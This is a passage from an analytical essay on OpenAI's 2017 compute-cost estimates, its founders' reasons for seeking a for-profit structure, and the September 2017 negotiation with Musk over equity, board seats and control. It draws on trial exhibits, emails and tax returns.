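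He sent that plan in reply to Musk's warning that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". An hour later Karpathy told Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding compute, and guessed that they might now be about half a billion dollars a year. He pointed out that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had earned about $20 billion in 2016, so DeepMind was cheap for it even with no revenue of its own.

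OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, including computing, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the charity's tax returns. DeepMind therefore spent at least 22 times as much. But Karpathy's figures are for a competitor's budget, and are weak evidence of what AGI would cost. If Sutskever was right about hardware, the most important figure was Google's spending on compute, which Karpathy left out.

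### One year of the July plan

Nobody published a full budget for the July 2017 plan. The sum below, which none of the founders wrote down, is an estimate of its main costs based on the memo and the standard pay offer.

The GPUs would have cost $12 million, and running them another $5 million to $6 million, for a total of $17 million to $18 million. Staff numbers were to rise from 55 in July 2017 to 80 in January 2018, and steady hiring towards the next target would have brought them to about 100 by July 2018. At $300,000 each, the average of about 79 people over the year would have cost about $23.6 million.

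Together these come to roughly $41 million. Musk was giving $5 million a quarter, or $20 million a year, so he was paying for about half of the plan. His donations would have covered the hardware and left about $2 million to $3 million for staff, enough for about ten people. OpenAI needed a second donor of Musk's size, or several smaller ones, to carry out even the first year.

The eventual figure of $10 billion was more than 800 times the $12 million that Sutskever wanted for GPUs. At $20 million a year, Musk would have needed 500 years to provide it. A determined group of donors could have funded the first year of the plan, but nobody in the emails seriously suggested that donations could cover the whole project.

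### What OpenAI actually spent

Tax-exempt charities in the United States file an annual return, Form 990, which shows their income and spending. ProPublica's figures for OpenAI's first three years are below. The pay column includes officers' compensation and other staff salaries, but not benefits or payroll taxes.

| Year | Contributions | Total spending | Pay | Pay as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
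| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $6.7 million | 59% |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $14.6 million | 51% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $13.2 million | 26% |

The July plan covered the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018. Spending in those two years averaged about $40 million a year, close to the reconstructed $41 million. But OpenAI spent less on pay than the standard offer would suggest, even though it paid its most senior researchers far more than $300,000. Its other costs were higher than in the reconstruction.

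Most of those other costs were probably for computing. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* lists the 2018 return line by line and gives no description for about $31 million of expenses. Rent, lawyers, travel and the other small items add up to about $5 million. If nearly all of the rest went on rented computers, OpenAI spent more on computing in 2018 than the July plan had allowed for a whole year, including buying the GPUs.

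OpenAI does not appear to have bought the GPUs. According to Siviq, all of OpenAI's equipment at the end of 2018 had originally cost less than $1.9 million, far below the $12 million in the plan. Altman mentioned "our own data centers" that December, but the charity's accounts show that it owned very little hardware. It rented machines from Google and was negotiating to move to Microsoft.

In 2018 OpenAI spent about a third of the $150 million that Brockman had given as an upper bound, so the shortfall does not prove him wrong. The return also does not show how much OpenAI would have spent if it had raised more. Of the year's contributions, $20 million came from a pledge a donor made in 2017, so new donations were only about $30 million.

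The short-term staffing plans were accurate. Brockman's target for the end of 2018 was 100 people, and OpenAI put its staff at around 100 when it announced the capped-profit company in March 2019. Siviq gives 113 employees for 2018, but such a count normally includes people who left during the year.

### When "billions" became "billions per year"

OpenAI gave its first public account of these estimates in March 2024. It wrote that in early 2017 the founders realised that AGI would require "vast quantities of compute" and began to calculate how much. It said they all understood that they would need "billions of dollars per year", far more than they thought they could raise as a nonprofit.

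The emails support part of this. The founders came to believe in 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars, and Musk received the memo containing the $10 billion estimate. His own lawyers wrote, in a filing that OpenAI quotes, that in 2017 the founders grew concerned that AGI would need more than donations could provide.

The date is less well supported. The earliest published document to make the argument about compute is the memo of 12 June 2017, and the first with a dollar figure is the memo of 12 July. OpenAI's December 2024 timeline again dated the realisation to "early 2017", but the emails it offered as evidence were from June and July. The founders may well have discussed the problem earlier, in conversation or in unpublished documents. The difference is only a few months, and an earlier date would not obviously help OpenAI, since it would mean the founders kept taking Musk's donations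 for longer before telling him how much more they needed.

The words "per year" are a bigger problem, because neither Sutskever nor Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed billions every year. Sutskever's July figure was a total for all the hardware, of which less than $20 million was for the next year. In his journal that November, Brockman gave $10 billion as an eventual sum and recorded Zilis asking how the nonprofit would raise "the billions". OpenAI dropped "per year" from the corresponding line of its December 2024 post, which mentions only "billions of dollars for the compute to build AGI".

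Sutskever's forecast could still lead to spending at that rate, but only much later. If hardware spending began at $12 million and grew by the same factor each year, that factor would have to be between 2.4 and 3.6 for the total to reach $10 billion after the six to eight years in his timetable. Spending would pass $2 billion a year only in the last two years, 2021 at the earliest. OpenAI could therefore have said the plan was heading toward billions per year, but as a description of what the founders thought they needed in 2017, that figure is too high by a factor of about a hundred.

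A yearly figure may first have come up in February 2018. According to the December 2024 post, Musk told staff at his farewell meeting to pursue the path they saw to "raising billions per year". OpenAI's posts of March 2024 and January 2026 describe the same remarks without "per year". OpenAI has not published notes or a recording from the meeting. The earliest published email with the phrase is from Musk, ten months later.

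Altman sent Musk a progress report on 17 December 2018. He offered to talk about fundraising and mentioned that "we should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". Nine days later, Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman that unless OpenAI changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". He added, "Even raising several hundred million won't be enough ..."

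Altman meant that OpenAI could pay its bills, while Musk meant that it could not catch Google. But the charity had only $18.9 million in cash at the end of 2018, enough for less than five months at that year's rate of spending. To reach two years, Altman must have been counting on money that had not yet arrived, either from donors or from investors in the company that OpenAI announced in March 2019.

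### The estimates beside OpenAI's spending today

Sutskever's $10 billion turned out to be far too low, as OpenAI spent almost $27 billion on research and development in 2024 and 2025. It spent $7.81 billion in 2024, according to accounts reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and about $19 billion in 2025, according to Cailian Press' *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) reported total spending of $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion.

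Spending has kept growing in 2026. OpenAI was on course to spend $45 billion more than it took in, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that planned compute spending rose from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in a July investor presentation, more than 85 times the 2017 ceiling.

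These figures cover more than Sutskever's estimate, which was for the hardware a research project would need. OpenAI now also pays for the computers that answer its customers' questions, and its research spending includes salaries. Even so, its research spending in 2025 alone was nearly twice what he had expected all the hardware to cost.

Musk's "billions per year" was a better guide to the eventual scale, but he was wrong that OpenAI had to have the money at once. By October 2019 it had secured $1 billion from Microsoft, which Altman stressed was cash rather than cloud computing credit (Fortune, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non profit has ever raised*, 2019). That single investment was well short of the billions a year that Musk had called the minimum, yet OpenAI released ChatGPT three years later.

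## Why the founders considered a for-profit in 2017

In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI told the court that it wanted a for-profit because, by 2017, it needed more capital to build AGI than it could raise from donations alone. Sutskever's memos from the summer of 2017, which gave a figure of up to $10 billion for hardware, support this. But Musk had begun to doubt the nonprofit form six months before the first memo, and his concern then was OpenAI's pace.

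### December 2016 to August 2017

In December 2016 Musk wrote to associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that he feared OpenAI would not catch up. He wrote that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" and that the "sense of urgency is not as high". The email became exhibit 559 at trial, and the lines Field quotes from it do not mention money. Musk was writing to people outside OpenAI, so the email is evidence of what he thought but not of what he had told the other founders.

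The legal form came up again the following July, in a memo about computer chips. Sutskever wrote on 12 July that someone whose name OpenAI redacted could build a card within two years that would put OpenAI "on an almost equal footing with Google". He considered Cerebras's design far better, if it was real. He had a "structural idea" for getting exclusive access to it and wanted to explain it on a call.

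The next night Brockman texted Zilis that he and Sutskever had discussed "the reverse merger idea a bit" with Musk. In a reverse merger, a private organisation usually joins an existing company, and its own people end up running the combined company. Brockman did not spell out the terms, but he presumably meant that OpenAI's team would join with Cerebras and take charge. A charity could not do this in the usual way, because it has no shares to swap for the start-up's. OpenAI would have had to pay cash, and it spent only $28.7 million in total in 2017. The hardware plan therefore gave the founders a reason to want a company, however much donors gave.

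According to the same text, the conversation then turned to OpenAI's structure, "independent of cerebras". Musk thought a nonprofit had been "def the right one early on" but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which Brockman did not list.

Buying Cerebras was still under consideration in September. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that any purchase would probably go through Tesla. They asked why OpenAI could not buy the company instead, since Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns.

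On 21 July Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, suggesting that this was "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and replied with three stages:

1. a nonprofit doing AI research, until the end of 2017
2. a for-profit doing AI research and hardware, starting in 2018
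3. a government project, for which he put the date as "??"

Musk answered that he had "a tentative game plan" to go over at the weekend. Any reasons Brockman gave for his three stages may be in the passage that followed them, which OpenAI redacted.

It is not obvious why China's interest was an argument for a company. Musk may have thought a company would move faster or keep its research secret more easily, though a charity can keep secrets too, and he and Sutskever had agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open as it approached AGI.

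On 11 August OpenAI's program beat leading professionals at one-against-one Dota 2. That night Musk wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." He offered to host a meeting at a "haunted mansion" he had just bought near San Francisco (exhibit 642). He did not say what the next step was, but OpenAI takes him to have meant the for-profit, which fits with the founders spending the next six weeks negotiating over one. The public victory was also a good moment to approach investors, and Sutskever had written in July that OpenAI's need for money would grow in "lockstep with increased magnitude of results".

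Altman's name does not appear on the published messages from July, but he may have taken part in the conversations or written emails that nobody has released. The published emails suggest that Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were the first to discuss replacing the nonprofit, and that Altman joined the discussion a month later.

### The argument from capital

Spelled out, OpenAI's explanation makes four claims:

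1. Building AGI would cost billions of dollars.
2. Donors would not give billions.
3. Investors would provide billions if they could own part of a company.
4. The founders turned towards a for-profit because they believed all of this.

The founders believed AGI would cost billions. Sutskever sent Musk the $10 billion estimate the day before they talked about structure. Gonzalez Rogers listed the founders' worry about capital among the undisputed facts in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. But they did not need all the money at once, and in November Brockman thought more money would not yet speed up the work.

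Their pessimism about donors came from trying to raise much smaller sums. OpenAI had announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, but by the end of 2017 it had recorded only $47 million in contributions. Brockman's journal entry of 6 November 2017, as OpenAI published it, includes Musk's complaints about other potential donors. Musk said he had "worked hard on gates" (Bill Gates), who had not even stopped by the office, and that several people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing. He put his own share of the cash at 70%. The tax returns suggest it was about half, roughly $25 million of the $47 million, though his share would have been higher in early November if other gifts arrived late in the year.

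Not all the founders had given what they had promised either. In 2015 Brockman asked Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for a donation and told her that he would give $100,000 and Altman $10 million. He acknowledged at trial that he never gave the $100,000, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026). In his deposition before the trial, he said he did not believe Altman had given the $10 million, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026).

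Altman talked to Zilis about donations on 22 September 2017, two days after the negotiations with Musk collapsed, and she told Musk what he had said (exhibit 159). By Altman's account, Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars, while he saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Even the higher estimate was a small fraction of $10 billion, which supports OpenAI's claim that donations would not be enough. However, the for-profit plan may itself have discouraged giving. Altman also told Zilis that Karnofsky, whose organisation was a major donor, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might give more if OpenAI remained a charity.

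The claim about investors has the least support from 2017. The published emails from July and August do not name any outside investor ready to put in a large sum. The founders expected Musk to provide most of the first round, which he described in an email of 13 September as "supermajority me". In practice, then, they were choosing whether Musk would fund OpenAI as a donor or as a shareholder.

Musk soon stopped believing that investors would pay for AGI. According to OpenAI, he said that autumn that the failure of the talks was a happy accident, because the company could never have raised enough. On 31 January 2018, Brockman reported a "very large appetite" for investment but only an "appetite" for donations. Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 showed that Brockman was right about investors, but in July 2017 the founders could only guess whether investors would provide the money.

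The order of events fits OpenAI's account of the founders' reasons, since the memo about capital came one day before the talk about structure. But Brockman wrote of "a number of reasons", and his journal helps show whether capital was the only important one. On 6 November he ranked a B-corp with an acceptable control structure first, a "non-profit w/ lots of funding" second, and quitting to do something of their own third.

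Brockman ranked a charity with "lots of funding" second, which suggests that a B-corp appealed to him for reasons besides capital. If capital had been the only reason to want a company, a well-funded charity should have suited him equally well. He may, however, have assumed that such a charity would still have less money than a company could raise. According to the same entry, Sutskever told the others that his preferences were not fixed and that he could be "made happy in the non-profit world".

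### Whether the founders tried donors first

The founders agreed on a for-profit before they had tried to raise anything close to the billions they needed in donations. On 13 July Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that he was going to Sun Valley, the yearly conference for media and technology executives in Idaho, to ask someone to donate. OpenAI redacted the person's name. Zilis replied to Brockman's text that there were others to ask too, and that she would try to help. Eight days later, before they could conclude that these requests had failed, Brockman had the for-profit scheduled for 2018.

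Musk had also promised in 2015 to cover whatever part of the $1 billion other donors did not provide. In the emails from the summer of 2017 that he and OpenAI have published, nobody asks him to keep that promise. A tenth of the outstanding amount would have been twice the cost of the first year of Sutskever's plan.

The deliberate effort to get results and raise money within the nonprofit came after the for-profit talks had failed. On 22 September, Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit. In early November they met Musk and, according to Brockman's notes, said they wanted "to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". OpenAI said in 2026 that they decided to try this "for a time to see what was achievable".

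So the founders ruled out donations in July based on a forecast. The forecast was reasonable, because they had collected only $47 million, more than half of it from one man by his own account, and had good reason to doubt they could raise $10 billion. But OpenAI cannot use the results of the later campaign to explain why its founders wanted a for-profit company in the summer of 2017.

OpenAI can use the emails to explain what it did afterwards. In its 2025 motion, OpenAI dated the decision to create a for-profit subsidiary to 2018. By then, the founders had spent some months asking for donations. Musk's lawyers could fairly object that the founders had made up their minds before they asked, and OpenAI could fairly reply that they changed the structure only after asking.

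### Speed, rivals and hardware

The rivalry with DeepMind explains part of the need for capital. If Sutskever's hardware forecast was right, a laboratory willing to wait two years could have bought the same computing power for about 1% of the price. The founders could not wait, because they wanted to reach AGI before Google did. A group with no rival would have needed far less money, or at least had much longer to raise it.

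In December 2016, Musk raised a different concern. He seems to have thought that people work less urgently at a charity, and larger donations would not have changed that. Neither Brockman nor Sutskever repeated the complaint in their July messages, so it is better evidence of Musk's reasons than of theirs.

Hardware also gave the founders a reason to consider a for-profit beyond the need for money. Sutskever wanted exclusive access to Cerebras's chips to keep them from competitors. OpenAI might have negotiated this as a rich customer, but owning Cerebras would have let it make the decision itself. Brockman's plan of 21 July called the future company a "hardware for-profit" as well as a research one. The idea lasted at least until March 2018, when, as Gonzalez Rogers recounts, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture that would sell AI training hardware and related services.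 Such a business would need a company even if donations met all of the founders' funding needs.

Musk could sometimes obtain hardware by asking for it. Sherwood News reported from the trial that in June 2017 Brockman thanked him for approaching Satya Nadella about access to 10,000 Nvidia GPUs for the Dota project. That was twice the size of the cluster Sutskever asked for in July. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Brockman whether Nadella would have taken a call from him at the time. Molo was playing up Musk's contribution, but Musk's access to Nadella also helps explain why Brockman and Sutskever wanted a company with Musk in it and came close to accepting his terms.

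### Staff pay and personal gain

A company can pay people partly in its own shares, while a charity has to pay cash or offer stock from other companies, as OpenAI had done with Y Combinator and SpaceX. At trial, Brockman described the for-profit as a way to attract investment and give employees a stake in the laboratory's success, according to Local News Matters. In a January 2018 email, he told Musk that pay was almost the only reason OpenAI was losing people. He wrote this six months after the founders agreed on a for-profit, but OpenAI had had the problem since its founding.

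Giving researchers shares in OpenAI would also have removed the safeguard in Altman's June 2015 plan, because their wealth would then have depended on what they built.

Brockman and Sutskever would have become large shareholders, and they admitted that this had influenced them. In their letter of 20 September 2017 to Musk and Altman, they wrote that they had let "the idea of financial return" two or three years away "drive our decisions". They said this was why they had not objected sooner to Musk's demand for control, writing "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" The admission is about how they behaved in the negotiation. They did not write that they had wanted a company in July in order to get rich, and elsewhere in the letter they offered to give up their equity to keep working with Musk.

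Brockman was blunter in his journal. He described the moment as "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and shortly afterwards wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In a later passage that Gonzalez Rogers quotes, he wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": their ability to choose and "the economics".

Sources disagree about when he wrote this. Gonzalez Rogers dates the entry to September 2017, Local News Matters to August 2017, and Sherwood News to 21 August 2018. The year 2018 must be wrong, because Musk had left the board six months earlier and there were no terms of his to accept. August and September 2017 both fall within the negotiations and after Brockman's three-stage plan of 21 July.

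The entry is strong evidence that Brockman wanted to be very rich and that he considered this when comparing deals. It is weaker evidence of why he wanted a for-profit, since he had already proposed one, but he is unlikely to have thought of money for the first time in August. The sum was also ambitious, because under the split he and Sutskever proposed that September, each would have held about 11% of the company. For Brockman's share to be worth $1 billion, the company would have had to be worth about $9 billion, or more if it issued new shares.

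According to the letter, the prospect of money had made Brockman and Sutskever too willing to accept Musk's control, but in the journal Brockman treated it as a reason to reject Musk's terms.

At trial, Brockman said a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He called the choice "a fork in the road". Sherwood News describes it as a choice between handing control to Musk and raising capital through a for-profit without him. In his deposition, Brockman accepted that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation and said "it definitely mattered". His account is believable, partly because it did not help him with the jury.

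Molo emphasized how much Brockman had gained. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), Brockman testified that his stake, for which he had put in no money, is now worth almost $30 billion. Molo asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he had not. But what Brockman kept in 2026 is poor evidence of what he intended in 2017.

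Brockman's stake in Cerebras could be more relevant. OpenAI later made deals with the chipmaker, and Brockman benefited from them. He testified that he believed he had disclosed his stake to Zilis, but acknowledged that he had no proof of ever disclosing it to Musk. If he already owned the stake in July 2017, he had a personal interest in the merger he and Sutskever were proposing.

Another journal entry, from a few days after 6 November 2017, is harder to interpret. Under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that they had been thinking of switching to a for-profit. Musk's side can read this as greed, but Brockman may have meant the capital OpenAI had to raise, which is what "the billions" meant in the 6 November entry. The word "making" is some evidence against the capital reading, since people normally speak of making a profit and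 raising capital.

Altman seems to have thought the other two men's wishes were a good enough reason to form a company. In Brockman's notes of 6 November, Altman says he cares most that they are "motivated + non-distracted", and that if the nonprofit would not make them happy, "let's figure out the b-corp". Musk also had financial hopes. OpenAI says he wanted most of the equity and told the others he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

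### What mixed motives prove

OpenAI can reasonably reply that Brockman's wish to become rich did not affect the cost of AGI, which depends on chips, electricity and salaries. He could want a fortune and also be right that a charity would never raise $10 billion. OpenAI has since spent far more than that, which shows that the founders did not invent the need for capital as a pretext.

The reply does less to support the claim that the founders acted because of that need. Brockman testified that personal wealth mattered to him, and people who expect to own shares have less reason to look hard for an alternative to issuing them. The lack of a donation campaign in the summer of 2017 is therefore more awkward for OpenAI than if the founders had stood to gain nothing.

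The need for capital also doesn't explain why the founders should have had large stakes. A company can sell shares to investors and pay its founders a salary. The usual justification for founders' shares is that talented people expect them, and Sutskever had given up a great deal of money by leaving Google. That justification is about pay, so it would apply even if computers were cheap.

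## The September 2017 negotiation over equity and control

By mid-August 2017 the four founders agreed that OpenAI needed a company, but they still had to decide who would own it, who would sit on its board and who would run it. Over the next month Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms, but on 20 September they wrote to him that they had made a mistake. He broke off the talks within ten minutes.

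### The late-August meeting and Zilis's memo

The founders met in late August to discuss the new company. Musk had just given Brockman and Sutskever Teslas, and Brockman told the jury in 2026 that "it felt like he was buttering us up", according to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Sutskever had brought Musk a painting of a Tesla in return. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* adds that Musk and Altman were competing at the time for Brockman and Sutskever's support.

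Brockman testified that Musk turned down an equal split of the shares, asked when the others would leave OpenAI, and said he would withhold funding until they decided. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, Musk stood up and stormed around the table, and Brockman worried that Musk would hit him. Brockman was a defendant, and his account of Musk's temper is hard to check, but documents from the same month support what he said about the funding.

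Brockman and Sutskever set out their concerns to Zilis on the last weekend of August. She sent Musk a summary just after midnight on the 28th (exhibit 152), noting that she was reporting their views and not recommending them. It contained seven open questions:

1. Did Musk require absolute control at the start?
2. How long would his control last, and what would follow it?
3. How much time would he give the company?
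4. What would he do with that time?
5. How should his control depend on the time he gave?
6. How would they divide the equity?
7. How much money would the company raise?

Brockman and Sutskever asked for very little on initial control. They asked whether there could be a "creative overrule provision" if everyone else disagreed with Musk. They were much firmer about how long his control would last. According to Zilis, an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI was "non-negotiable". Musk could be in charge for two or three years, but after that power had to be distributed, whatever happened to the other three founders.

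They would accept Musk having more control if he gave more time, or less control if he gave less time. They objected to "less time / more control" because they feared he would make decisions without knowing enough. Zilis thought five to ten hours a week of his time would satisfy them, even if he had "near full control". According to The Mendocino Voice, Brockman again said at trial that Musk had been hard to reach and lacked a deep understanding of AI.

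Musk replied to Zilis seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage the two men to start their own company. He wrote that he had "had enough", but he kept negotiating for another three weeks.

### The withheld donation

Musk had been giving OpenAI $5 million a quarter. The charity's fiscal sponsor acknowledged a payment in June 2017, and the next was due in August. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI’s beginnings in trial* gives May 2017 as the end of his $38 million in contributions. That date fits the last of the quarterly payments but is too early for the rent.

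Later in August, Birchall wrote to Musk that he had "held off" on the next payment and asked whether to keep holding it. Musk told him to keep holding it. The Verge lists the exchange as exhibit 662. In another email, Birchall explained that the payment was "ready to go out" when he learned that Musk had told Brockman and Sutskever the funding "would be on pause until they came to terms" on the way forward. The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (2026) quotes that email from the trial.

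So Musk stopped the funding between the Dota victory on 11 August and the end of that month, before the September texts about his share, the board proposal, the registration of the company and the letter. By 20 September, when he wrote that he would "no longer fund OpenAI" without a commitment, he had been withholding the payment for at least 20 days. The 2018 date that Piedmont Exedra gives for the end of his donations is therefore too late.

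The order of events within August is less certain. The newsletter Briefs reports that Zilis told Teller, Musk's chief of staff, that OpenAI was "likely to realize this week" that the money was missing, and that this would have a "big psychological impact". That is hard to reconcile with Birchall's email, in which Brockman and Sutskever already knew. Musk may have told them after Zilis wrote, or they may have known while the rest of the laboratory did not. Zilis's summary of 28 August also omits the missing payment, which suggests that they learned of it later, though she may have seen no need to tell Musk about his own decision.

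Brockman testified that Musk stopped the donations to press the others to accept his terms. Musk told the jury that, as far as he knew, stopping them had never left OpenAI unable to cover a critical expense. The charity's accounts partly support him, since it took in more than it spent in 2017. But $5 million was about 70% of an average quarter's spending that year, and nobody at OpenAI could know in August whether other donors would make up the difference.

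According to Birchall, the money depended on the founders reaching an agreement, including on Musk's own shares and power. This differs from stopping donations because a charity is about to become a company, which a donor might reasonably do. Musk was also co-chair of the charity whose income he was holding back.

### The cap table

On 4 September Brockman and Zilis exchanged texts about what Musk wanted. One of them wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60", meaning 50% to 60% of the company. OpenAI attributes the line to Zilis, but it could also be Brockman's answer to her question about what the shares were for.

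Brockman and Sutskever then drew up a cap table on that basis. Birchall sent Musk what he called a "more user friendly version" of it that month (exhibit 153). Musk would own 51.20%, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would own 11.01% each, for a total of 84.23%. The remaining 15.77% was presumably for employees, whom the table listed by name or nickname, each with a proposed share.

Brockman and Sutskever had therefore proposed the cap table that would have given Musk a majority, though only after he had made clear that he would not take less. In August, Zilis had thought they would be satisfied with stakes slightly more than a tenth the size of Musk's, but the table would have given each of them a stake more than a fifth the size of his.

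That month Brockman sent Musk a cap table for approval and explained that Sutskever could invest more than $2.5 million if Altman or Brockman lent him money, with stock as security. Musk replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here. I'm not ok with this" (exhibit 679). The table may have been the one with the 51.20% or another version. The exhibit numbers mostly follow date order, which would put his complaint before 13 September, when he wrote that he was pleased with the discussions on equity.

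The Verge's description of the cap table mentions no stake for the nonprofit. All four negotiators would have become shareholders in a company built on the nonprofit's research, and no one in the published messages asks what the nonprofit should receive in return. The founders expected the nonprofit to survive in some form, but if they had completed the deal on these terms, it would have owned nothing comparable to the stake it has today.

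### The board proposal

Shares mattered less than they would in an ordinary company, because the founders planned to assign board seats by agreement. In the texts of 4 September, Zilis understood the proposal to mean that Musk would always have three seats or 25% of the board, whichever was greater, and that "all the power rests with the board". She asked what power the shares would then carry.

Sutskever suggested a board of six, with three seats for Musk and one each for himself, Brockman and Altman (exhibit 686). On such a board, Musk could have blocked any decision but not passed one alone. In the early hours of 13 September, Musk answered that his investment round should appoint "four (not three) seats". Common stockholders would elect the other three directors, who would in practice be Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the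 company, but this will change quickly".

Musk expected the board to grow to 12 people, or more likely 16 if it really ended up "deciding the fate of the world". Each new lead investor would probably bring a director, and the company would add independent members. The table shows how his share of the votes would fall if his four appointees voted together.

| Board size | Musk's four seats | The three common seats | Votes needed to add another member |
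|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 43% | 6 of 7 |
| 8 | 50% | 38% | 7 of 8 |
| 9 | 44% | 33% | 8 of 9 |
| 12 | 33% | 25% | 11 of 12 |
| 16 | 25% | 19% | 15 of 16 |

Musk worked out the last row himself. He wrote that with 16 directors "we would have 7/16 votes", counting his four seats and the other founders' three. His own influence would be 25%, which he called "my min comfort level". The founders together would be two votes short of a majority. He thought "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited to join was truly against them.

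Under the plan, Musk would have started with four of seven board votes, and his share would have fallen to a third only after five more people joined. Bloomberg describes the plan as four seats on a 12-member board, which makes his share look like a third from the beginning.

Under Musk's proposal, the board could add a member only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could have blocked an appointment. Musk's four appointees on a board of seven would have lost their majority when an eighth director joined, and the others could have outvoted them once there were nine. But his appointees could have blocked both appointments and kept their majority indefinitely. The same rule applied to removing directors, so the others could not have voted his appointees out.

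The rule also restricted Musk, because any two of Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could have stopped him from filling the board with his friends. But if the two sides had blocked each other, the board would have stayed at seven members, and Musk would have kept his majority.

Musk had a practical reason to let the board grow, because the company would need far more money than he meant to provide and large investors often ask for a seat. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026), he defended the plan at trial by saying that he would have been providing almost all the money, so "it seems like initial control would make sense." He said he would not have kept control as more investors joined.

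This is a good argument about the shares. If the company had issued new shares equal to 2.5% of the existing ones, and Musk had bought none, his 51.20% would have fallen below half. But selling shares would not automatically have changed the board, which held the power. An investor could have bought a large stake and still needed the approval of Musk's appointees to get a seat. When Musk promised that control would "change quickly", he was predicting what he himself would allow. Brockman and Sutskever had asked in August for a fixed limit of two or three years, but his email gave no date.

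Having the fourth seat immediately made a difference only on the small early board, where it turned Musk's half of the votes into a majority. He could have argued that he needed it to keep 25% of a board of 16, but under the formula that Zilis described on 4 September, he would have gained a fourth seat anyway once the board grew that large.

Musk added that he did not expect to fill his seats at once. If he had sat alone with the other three founders, he would have had one vote in four, but he could have taken a majority at any time by filling his remaining seats. He also wrote that a single director's vote is almost never decisive, because good boards are rational. If he believed that, he gave up little by accepting Sutskever's three seats. A board vote did matter in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman.

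### The company and the post of chief executive

On a call that September, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that he would start work on the public benefit corporation the next day. He then texted Zilis and others that they should "get going on creating the OpenAI B Corp", as he had promised the two men (exhibit 691). On 15 September Birchall registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. in Delaware. OpenAI compares the name with SpaceX's full name, Space Exploration Technologies Corporation.

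OpenAI's counterclaims describe the registration as Musk "implementing his plan" to take control. The text supports a milder account, in which he was keeping a promise to two co-founders, who also wanted a company. Registering a company does not determine who owns it or sits on its board, and the founders never moved OpenAI's work into this one.

Musk testified that the 2017 discussions were just "brainstorming" and that the new company turned out not to be needed. The founders signed nothing, but by mid-September they were well past brainstorming. They had a cap table with employees' names on it, a detailed plan for the board and a registered company. According to OpenAI, Musk had also invited the others to check his references with people who had worked closely with him. One of those people warned that he tended to vilify people who left his companies.

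They still had no chief executive. In August Zilis had told Birchall that "Greg 100% doesn't want to run it" and that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely" (exhibit 646). Sutskever ran the research, which left Musk and Altman as the obvious candidates. Musk told the others he had to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. Altman wanted the title as well, and Brockman and Sutskever complained in their letter that his reasons kept changing.

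Altman seems to have been the slowest to agree to Musk's terms. Musk's text about creating the company ended, "Still no word from Sam Altman btw." Brockman and Sutskever later credited Altman for having "stood his ground" on the long-term control of AGI, a question they had been ready to ignore. He may well have acted on principle, but he also stood to lose the job he wanted if Musk got his way.

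The founders also discussed who would succeed Musk. According to Bloomberg, Altman testified that Musk had not thought about it much but said "maybe I should pass it to my children". OpenAI's January 2026 post also says that Musk talked about his children controlling AGI and told the others he needed full control because he had been burned without it before. Both accounts come from his opponents. If they are accurate, Musk was thinking about control that would outlast him, which does not fit well with control that would "change quickly".

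### The letter of 20 September

On 19 September Brockman and Sutskever were considering their "final commitment", which would involve a non-solicit agreement. At 2:08 the next afternoon, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter from himself and Brockman, headed "Honest Thoughts". The two wrote that they had held back several important concerns because they were afraid of damaging the relationship or losing Musk and Altman as partners.

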